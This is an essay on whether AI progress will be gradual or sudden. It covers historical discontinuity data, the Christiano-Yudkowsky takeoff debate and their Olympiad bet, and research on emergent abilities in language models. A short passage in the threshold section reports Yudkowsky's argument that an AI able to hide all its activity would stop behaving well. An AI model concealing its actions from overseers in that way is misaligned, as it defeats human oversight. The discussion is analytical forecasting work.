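The claim that a slightly worse version usually comes first is about technology in general, so it can be tested against history. Katja Grace's group spent several years looking for exceptions. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a sudden jump, many from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora. It then gathered data on 38 trends, including ship size, the price of books and deaths from syphilis.

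Researchers measured the size of a jump by extending the earlier trend and counting how many years it would have taken to reach the same point. The tallest buildings, for example, took about seven thousand years to go from 5 meters to 13, and then Egypt built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 meters. Reaching that height would have taken about another 43,000 years if buildings had kept growing by the same number of meters each year, or about 11,500 if they had kept growing by the same percentage. The pyramid was thousands of years early by either measure, though the size of the jump depends heavily on the choice of curve.

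Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. For 48 of them, the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to be very remarkable. Another five were clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The remaining ten were clear jumps of more than a hundred years:

| Event | Date | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure |
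| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span |
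| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power relative to TNT |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1958 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

AI Impacts found no clear jump in progress from many famous inventions, including penicillin, the printing press and Eli Whitney's cotton gin. The image-labeling network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, and chess programs improved so evenly that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

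Four of the ten jumps involve crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a plane couldn't cross nonstop until it could fly about 1,600 miles. By the time one did, planes had been getting faster for sixteen years, and it crossed about four times as fast as the record liner. The missile was similar, because a rocket that coasts for most of its flight must go extremely fast to cross an ocean. It cut the time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks that someone watching the trends in rocket speed could have predicted this jump. So steady improvement can produce a sudden effect when a use has a minimum requirement. This could happen with AI if, for example, companies would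 not let it run a project alone until it was reliable enough, and it reached that point after years of steady improvement.

Other jumps happened because someone wanted an extreme machine for reasons of their own. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought that was a good idea. Its holds were never full, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles up, while the previous record AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. It was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. There was probably little other use for a shell that went so high, so it isn't surprising that nobody had first built a gun that could fire one ten miles up.

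This pattern supports Christiano's point about how many people are trying. Grace separated features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including unclear ones, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. Jumps were also more common in features than in measures close to the purpose of the activity. Grace had not directly tested whether trends are smoother when more effort goes into them, and left that question for later. Still, AI companies compete hard to make their models useful, and usefulness is the kind of measure that jumped less often.

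Nuclear weapons are the strongest counterexample to Christiano's view. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as powerful. The United States wanted this result and spent the equivalent of $23 billion on it, so neglect can't explain the jump. The bomb used a newly discovered source of energy, it needed a critical mass of material, and by the time anyone understood that it was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, also jumped after a surprise in basic physics. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvins. In 1986, researchers found it near that limit in an unexpected kind of material, and the next year a related material superconducted at over 90 kelvins.

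Even whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, so a chart of explosive power per dollar might show nothing unusual in 1945. This supports Christiano's case, because his prediction is about economic output. It offers less reassurance that new technology won't take people by surprise, since a single plane could destroy a city, whatever the bomb cost.

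#### How often jumps happen

Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one clear jump of more than a hundred years. That is an upper bound for technology in general, since people had suggested many of the cases because they seemed sudden. *a prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate check of fifty technologies, twelve of which looked like big jumps. If a third of those twelve held up under closer study, the rate would be four in fifty, or 8%, and even this may be too high.

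Grace also gives the frequency of jumps in two other ways. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any given year, or about 1% in a decade, but such jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in these trends. The chance of a jump in AI before 2036 looks negligible if we use the yearly figure. The 14% figure is probably the better guide, because AI may go through as much progress in ten years as shipbuilding did in several centuries. Both figures have the same bias from how people chose the cases.

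Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes large jumps easy to miss in fast-moving fields. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump is about seventeen doublings, which would take a single new model from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 145,000 hours, or more than seventy years of full-time work. A jump from one hour to a thousand would be astonishing but would still fall short of the survey's lowest threshold. A finding that AI has had no ten-year jumps is therefore only weak evidence that its steps will be small enough for people to handle.

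How far the *Great Eastern* was ahead of its time depends on the shape of the earlier trend. It was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing by a steady amount or a steady percentage. But the sizes of British warships fit a hyperbola better, a curve on which growth keeps accelerating until it becomes infinite at a certain date. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. This matters for Christiano's view because he regards AI as the next step in the roughly hyperbolic growth of the world economy. Relying on such a curve is risky, though. The one for warships implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but ships apparently didn't grow much for several decades after that.

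Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the pace of progress. The pace changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the last of them 146.5 meters high. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in pace a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump may not be followed by a pause in which people can adjust.

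AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that a jump is unlikely unless AGI differs from other technologies in some relevant way, and calls the arguments for such a difference "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That seems a fair reading of the record. However, the group's estimate of how rare jumps are excludes the moment when a measure first rises from zero. People who expect a sudden arrival often have in mind a machine that can do something no earlier machine could do, so the estimate leaves out the kind of case they worry about most.

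### From beginner to champion

Only two of the 38 trends were about AI, so AI Impacts also looked at how long machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Yudkowsky had argued that the human range is narrow. He placed the village idiot and Einstein close together compared with the distance from a mouse to either of them, so a machine that reached the village idiot's level would soon pass Einstein's.

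Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The measure is the Elo rating, which rises when a player does better than expected against rated opponents. A program may have reached a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957, but that date is uncertain because it comes from a chart that cites no source. In 2006, the program Rybka had a rating of 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, then the highest of any human. Kasparov had lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, but one match doesn't establish who is stronger overall.

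The best programs improved very gradually, gaining 2,102 points in 49 years, or about 43 points a year. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, counting a draw as half. With a 43-point lead, the best program of a typical year would have scored only 56% against the best of the year before.

AI took decades to cross the human range in other games too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts the time for draughts, or checkers, at about 38 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level in that video game. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates more than 30 years for Go, ending in 2017, though the ratings of the early programs are informed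 guesses.

Go programs improved much faster near the end than they had before. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that in six months, programs went from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. In October 2017, a newer version of AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee, won 89 out of 100 games against the version from May. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of 363 points in five months, which would take more than eight years at the average pace in chess. Go players had thirty years with programs that were weaker than professionals and less than two with programs near the level of the best humans. The programs did come in a sequence, but for most of that time they gave little idea of what the last ones would be like.

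Yudkowsky argues from the similarity of human brains. If the brains of a mediocre player and a champion are almost identical, it seems that an engineer should need only a small change to turn one into the other. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* replies that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if improving on the best brains were extremely hard. By the same reasoning, the wide differences among people don't show that AI will take a long time to cross the range of human ability. The time machines have taken to cross it in the past is better evidence.

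That evidence comes mostly from board games, and progress in image labeling was much faster. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, the standard test. This may be partly because computing power and research effort were growing much faster by then than in the early decades of chess. If computers doubled in power every eighteen months, the 49 years of chess progress included about 33 doublings. At the elevenfold yearly growth in effective compute estimated for language models, 33 doublings would take between nine and ten years. This comparison is rough, and it leaves out the better methods that chess programmers found. But it suggests that chess progress took decades partly because computers improved more slowly then, and that an equally long sequence of machines can now arrive much sooner.

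## The case against a gradual sequence

Chess programs improved for half a century and surpassed every human player, but they still couldn't do anything else. For Brooks's argument to work, steady improvement has to lead to the very capable machine, and the last few steps have to be small enough for people to learn something from one machine about the next. Some critics doubt that today's improvements lead to such a machine. Others think they do, but expect the last steps to be much larger than the earlier ones.

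### Steps that may not lead to the goal

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who attacked AI research in the 1960s, accused the field of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Researchers assumed that they had been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so they counted any improvement, however trivial, as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. A taller tree would bring the monkey even closer to the moon, but no tree is tall enough to reach it, and climbing trees doesn't teach anyone how to build a rocket.

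Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, updated the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions, the first being that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3, each hailed as a step toward something much bigger. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle has always been common sense. By this she means the basic knowledge of space, time, causes and living things that infants have, along with the ability to form abstractions and draw analogies. The expert systems of the 1980s failed in new situations because the specialists who wrote their rules relied on knowledge they weren't aware of and so left out. In her account, deep learning often reaches the right answer by a shortcut,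 a statistical pattern in the training data that fails when the situation changes.

If Mitchell is right, living with today's machines does little to prepare us for living with a generally intelligent one, which would be a different kind of machine. It is also hard to say how far away such a machine is, because someone could find a missing ingredient next year as easily as next century. Mitchell's paper, written to explain why AI keeps disappointing people, nonetheless reads as a reason to expect a long wait. Mitchell quotes Brooks as saying that ever-faster computers had kept researchers thinking they were making progress, when "maybe we haven't been". That is hard to reconcile with Brooks's reassuring sequence of machines, unless the sequence has yet to begin.

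The argument works well against narrow programs, since Deep Blue led to nothing more general. Mitchell put GPT-3 on the same list, but its successors are much larger networks of broadly the same kind, and a single one can write software, solve research-level mathematics and hold a conversation. In 2021, Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, and ChatGPT came out the following year. Dreyfus had claimed that digital computers could not translate ordinary language at all.

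If AI skills were independent, a model that did well at one would be no better than average at the others. Researchers can test this by calculating how much of the variation in many models' benchmark scores a single factor would account for. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts it at 79.4%; by its estimate, random scores would produce a figure above about 15% only one time in twenty. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks, and gives 40% to 60% as the usual figure for the general factor in human intelligence tests. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, not much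 lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

These figures probably make AI ability look more unified than it is. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Skills can also rise together without a common cause, as height and vocabulary do in children, and companies train each new model on mathematics, code and much else at once. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, much smaller pattern, in which some models do well as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. The pattern is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models often fit it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes Epoch's single capability score, acknowledges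 that one number predicts benchmark results well but can't fully describe what a model can do.

A more basic limit is that the method only detects differences between models. If every model lacked the same part of common sense, the single factor would look just as strong, so the statistics can't prove that nothing is missing.

Even so, the strong form of the objection, which treated each success as an isolated trick, has held up poorly. Since GPT-3, one kind of system has improved at many tasks at once. Mitchell's complaint about benchmark names has held up better. She noted that researchers name tests after broad skills, such as reading comprehension, when the tests cover only a limited version of the skill. High scores still overstate how well systems do real work.

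### Predecessors that make no difference

In 2021, Yudkowsky called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow", as Mitchell might have, because it had memorized surface patterns across a huge amount of text and did not generalize far beyond them. But he concluded that someone would eventually find a deeper kind of generality, and that the change would then be enormous. On September 14 that year, he wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay about takeoff speeds, and the two then argued online for about two hours. The transcript is still the most detailed record of the disagreement.

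Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before an extremely powerful one. He argued that this can make no difference, because a predecessor can have most of the technology and almost none of the effect. Before the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago, there was a reactor that was almost able to run, but only an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

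He also expected regulation to keep the intermediate machines from having much economic effect. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time is spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. Weaker AI would keep running into such barriers until some system was powerful enough to get around them. He therefore mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

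Christiano replied that sudden jumps happen all the time in individual projects, where one missing trick can turn a useless network into a working one. He didn't expect them in the world's best system, because people at the frontier have already taken the easy gains. He argued that if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have done it first. He also thought that if strange prototypes could go straight from doing nothing to transforming the world, smaller jumps of the same kind should appear in ordinary industries.

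Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about AlphaGo for the same reason. Christiano argued that a large laboratory had entered a field where the best programs came from individual programmers, which produced a jump equal to a few years of progress. He thought such a jump would be much harder once an industry had spent trillions of dollars on research. But his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

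Yudkowsky answered that breakthroughs often come from areas close to the well-funded ones. When the Wright brothers flew, the world was spending a great deal on ways to travel, but hardly any of it on airplanes. This is a weakness in Christiano's argument, because whether a field counts as crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. After any surprise, a defender can say that the successful idea belonged to a small field of its own. The weakness matters less than it did in 2021, since the most capable AI systems are now also the best funded, but it would matter again if the decisive advance came from outside the best-funded projects.

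### Thresholds

Some processes behave very differently on either side of a threshold, and Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Let k be the average number of new splits that each one causes. After n rounds, a reaction that began with one split is producing kⁿ splits per round. With k at 0.999, the reaction dies out, shrinking to about one 22,000th of its starting size after 10,000 rounds. Raising k by 0.2%, to 1.001, makes the reaction run away, growing about 22,000-fold over the same number of rounds.

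Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of AI that improves itself, but thresholds could matter elsewhere too. He argued that an AI has a reason to behave well if it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, but not if it can hide everything. A small gain in ability could then completely change its behavior.

Christiano doubted that AI would cross such a threshold at full strength. If very general ability is extremely useful, designers will try to get it as early as possible, even in a slow or expensive system, so the first general system would be weak. Yudkowsky called this very plausible but said it didn't establish what Christiano needed, because it sets no lower limit on how long the weak system takes to become strong after someone gives it a hundred times as much compute. A machine that had only just become general might also already be able to write code and do exact arithmetic, which no early human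 could do.

Yudkowsky seems right about that gap in the argument. A late threshold would be dangerous, and an early one gives people some time, but how much depends on how fast the systems improve afterward. The nuclear comparison is more hopeful in one respect: k rises smoothly, so an engineer who measures it as well as the output can see the threshold coming. AI has no agreed equivalent of k. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it directly. Its rise from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a third-tier journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Someone who later found the right measure would see the same steady growth in both years.

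### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky's favorite example was human evolution. By Alexander's account, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and people. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer monkey, while the second produced language, mathematics and spaceships. Evolution had selected human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, but those brains could also build nuclear power plants. Since relatively few genes changed, Yudkowsky inferred that a small change in design can sometimes add a very wide range of abilities at once.

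There were intermediate creatures, such as *Homo erectus*, which spread over most of the Old World and probably had language but not mathematics. But the whole transition took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales this to the history of AI since the 1950s and gets about one year between a chimpanzee-level machine and a human-level one. Alexander calls the comparison very forced, and nothing suggests that the two histories run at proportional speeds. The comparison does show that a sequence can contain every intermediate step and still go by too fast to be useful.

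Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to create technology. A talent for science was of very little use in their surroundings, so simple changes that would have made them far better at it could go unused for millions of years. Traits under selection change gradually, but other traits can change very quickly. AI developers aim directly at useful ability, so usefulness should rise more evenly.

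The history of technology offers some support for this, since the features of a product jumped much more often than measures close to its purpose. Alexander had found the chimpanzee example troubling but came to think it should not count for much. Yudkowsky still argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small change with huge consequences, so such changes exist and a developer might find one too. That follows, but it doesn't establish how likely this is or whether weaker versions would be useful enough for someone to build first. Christiano's reply also has a weakness. Developers want useful ability, but the first and largest stage of training a language model rewards it only for predicting text. Yudkowsky noted that many abilities seemed to appear together between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

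### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky kept looking for something to bet on, and in November 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year up to 2025, under time limits like those for human contestants. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022.

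Christiano had at first thought a gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within a week, after looking at past problems and the scores that medals require. He evidently wrote a later comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, blaming a common tendency to overestimate how hard the tasks in one's own field are for machines. At one point before the 2025 contest, the market probability of a gold was 45%. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano confirmed that the market should pay out.

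Yudkowsky won narrowly. He had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, or two-thirds to one-third. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's advantage would have been only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano acknowledged that even a shift to two-thirds is generous, because the bet compared a few hours of thought on each side. Yudkowsky had also thought a gold unlikely, and one commenter on the post who gave it 30% outdid him by nearly as much as he outdid Christiano.

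The result is evidence more about how fast AI progresses than about whether it progresses in jumps. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* said in advance that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in machines that prove theorems. Christiano nevertheless expected a gold to raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that a burst of engineering effort matters more than the slow growth of models. That seems a large change for one contest. An AI from Google DeepMind had also reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before the gold that won Yudkowsky the bet. Christiano's general view would predict a slightly weaker predecessor of this kind.

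### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed strongly about the final stage of AI development, but mostly not about the next few years. AI revenue was the natural test of Christiano's view, because a sudden jump in it would count against him whatever the technology. Yudkowsky didn't predict such jumps, because he expected regulation to keep even impressive AI from earning much. He also thought that the crucial advance might not greatly improve performance on existing tasks at first, so most benchmarks couldn't test their disagreement either.

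Christiano and Yudkowsky also considered betting on Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. Christiano guessed that its value might start below $10 million a year and double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet on anything other than Christiano's curve, but they couldn't agree on how to measure a jump. The curve was far too low. Starting from $10 million in 2021, it reaches $320 million in 2026. If coding supplied just 1% of Anthropic's revenue of about $65 billion a year, that alone would be twice as much. This is another error about the speed of progress, and it doesn't show that progress came in a jump.

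Economic growth looked more promising. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would favor Christiano's view if AI clearly caused it, but Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended without it. He named other events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view than his own, including a $10 trillion training run and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect those either, at least not before the dangerous period.

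Christiano complained that someone who claims events have proved him right must be able to say beforehand what he expects. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's citing AlphaGo and GPT-3 as support, because a view that allows almost anything before the threshold can't gain much support from what happens before it. But the view could still be true, since it may be about a period that nobody has observed yet.

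### A smooth average of sudden paths

Some of the disagreement may also come from confusing an expected path with an actual one. Suppose that AI has 100 points of ability left to gain, and that all of them depend on one discovery that is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years. The expected gain rises by 10 points a year, but the actual gain stays at zero until the discovery and then jumps to 100.

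The same 100 points could instead come from a hundred separate discoveries, each worth one point and equally likely to come in any of the ten years. The expected path is the same, but the actual path now stays close to it. After five years, the total will usually be between 40 and 60.

A forecaster who draws a smooth curve may expect gradual progress or may be averaging over futures that include abrupt jumps, and readers can't tell which from the curve alone. Christiano put about one chance in three on a fast takeoff, so his average includes some very abrupt futures. He expects the remaining progress to come from many small advances, while Yudkowsky thinks that one or a few could account for most of it. A smooth record so far supports Christiano's view only to the extent that future advances resemble past ones.

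## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly from history and analogy. Researchers can test the question more directly with language models, by training a series of models that differ mainly in size and checking whether an ability improves steadily with size or appears all at once. The result depends heavily on what they measure.

### The quantity that improves smoothly

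Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. At each point, the model gives every possible token a probability. Its loss at that point is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large sample of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 11%, its loss would be 2.2. At 17%, its loss would be about 1.8.

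Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers add training text, compute and parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. In the simplest form, a model with N parameters has a loss of

L(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a constant and α is a negative number. Every tenfold increase in size then cuts the loss by the same percentage. If α were −0.1, for example, each tenfold increase would cut it by about a fifth, and a thousandfold increase would halve it. More careful versions add a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

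A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit a curve and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. But people who use or worry about a model want to know whether it can add, write a working program or break into a computer, and they can't learn that directly from its loss.

### Abilities that seemed to switch on

Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which models did not improve steadily. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. To find examples, they gathered published results for five families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and plotted each model's score against its training compute. In most of these tests, the model got a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training. On an emergent task,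 scores stay near chance across a wide range of compute and then rise well above it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers as an example. GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several factors of ten, then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and 2 × 10^22 operations. For LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations.

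For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The largest gain came with the largest increase in size, since the second model was only about twice the size of the first, while the third was 13 times the size of the second. Measured in odds, as with benchmark forecasts, progress was slower in the second step. The odds of a right answer doubled 2.8 times for each doubling of size in the first step and 1.5 times in the second. Extending the first trend would have predicted about 99% for the largest model, which is too high. The jump was therefore less mysterious than it looks on an ordinary chart, though this comparison is rough because a score of 1% is hard to measure accurately.

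Another jump misled people at the time. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later beat chance with PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3 but was trained with about eight times as much compute.

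The size at which an ability appears can also change. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not, perhaps because of better training data. Training models to follow instructions at first helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon made it work with 11 billion. A rule that models below a certain size are safe could therefore become wrong within a year.

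Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergent". In physics, a property is emergent when it allows a new and simpler description, whether or not it appears abruptly. For example, engineers can describe the flow of water without tracking its molecules. The complaint about terminology is reasonable, but forecasters care mainly about whether abilities appear abruptly.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

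In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the models improve smoothly and that the scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and that it earns credit only if all ten are right. Its expected score is then p^10:

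| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right, raising its accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% removes more than half of its errors but adds only 11 points to its score. Going from 80% to 99% adds another 80 points. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a very low score often gets zero. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.1% will get zero about nine times out of ten, the same result as a model that can't do the task at all.

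Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. They asked four versions, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for a completely correct answer, the ability seemed to appear suddenly on problems with four- or five-digit answers. They then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens would have to change to make each one right, and the improvement became smooth. By using a larger set of questions, they also found that the smallest models did better than chance even under the strict rule.

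"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an answer that exactly matches the correct one, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. That percentage is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks used those rules. But the sudden jumps in performance disappeared when LaMDA's multiple-choice answers were rescored with a measure that gives partial credit based on the probability the model assigned to each option.

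Researchers have also created apparent jumps in ability on purpose. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

This explains the arithmetic results well. Schaeffer and colleagues argued only that some claimed cases of emergence were illusions, and they explicitly left open the possibility of real emergence. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the right answers improved while the scores were still flat, but this didn't let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

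*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that mixing easy and hard questions, like the choice of scoring rule, can create a false jump. It adds that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the questions, the prompt and the scoring rule. Several findings since 2022 have survived at least a change of scoring rule.

### Abilities that wait for a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than thirty models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models ranged from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers evaluated them on twelve tests. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were the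 broad exam MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and math word problems in each language. On these, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve.

Changing the scoring rule did not remove the threshold. On the two exams, the probability that models gave to the right option also began to rise only after the loss had fallen far enough. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used for LaMDA, improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, so lower is better. However, it can improve without the model getting better at identifying the right answer. A model that gives 100% to one of four options at random scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. This makes the LaMDA result less convincing, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

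Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the improvement was more delayed than sudden. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small models learning to resume a sequence they had seen earlier. Larger models learned this from fewer examples, but all the models learned it at about the same loss, except the smallest model on one of the abilities.

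Once a threshold is known, forecasters can use scaling laws to predict when a planned model will pass it. But finding the threshold requires a model that has already crossed it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed near chance on all four difficult tests, so their scores would not have revealed where the threshold was. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

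### Sudden changes during training

Some abilities appear abruptly within a single training run. The best-known example is learning from the prompt, in which a model uses earlier text to predict later text. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes an analysis of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. In every model with more than one layer, this ability improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Earlier text reduced the loss by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 afterward. At the same time, the models formed induction heads, which are mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

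*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how such changes happen in Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training. It covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the runs at the two largest sizes eventually learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between runs.

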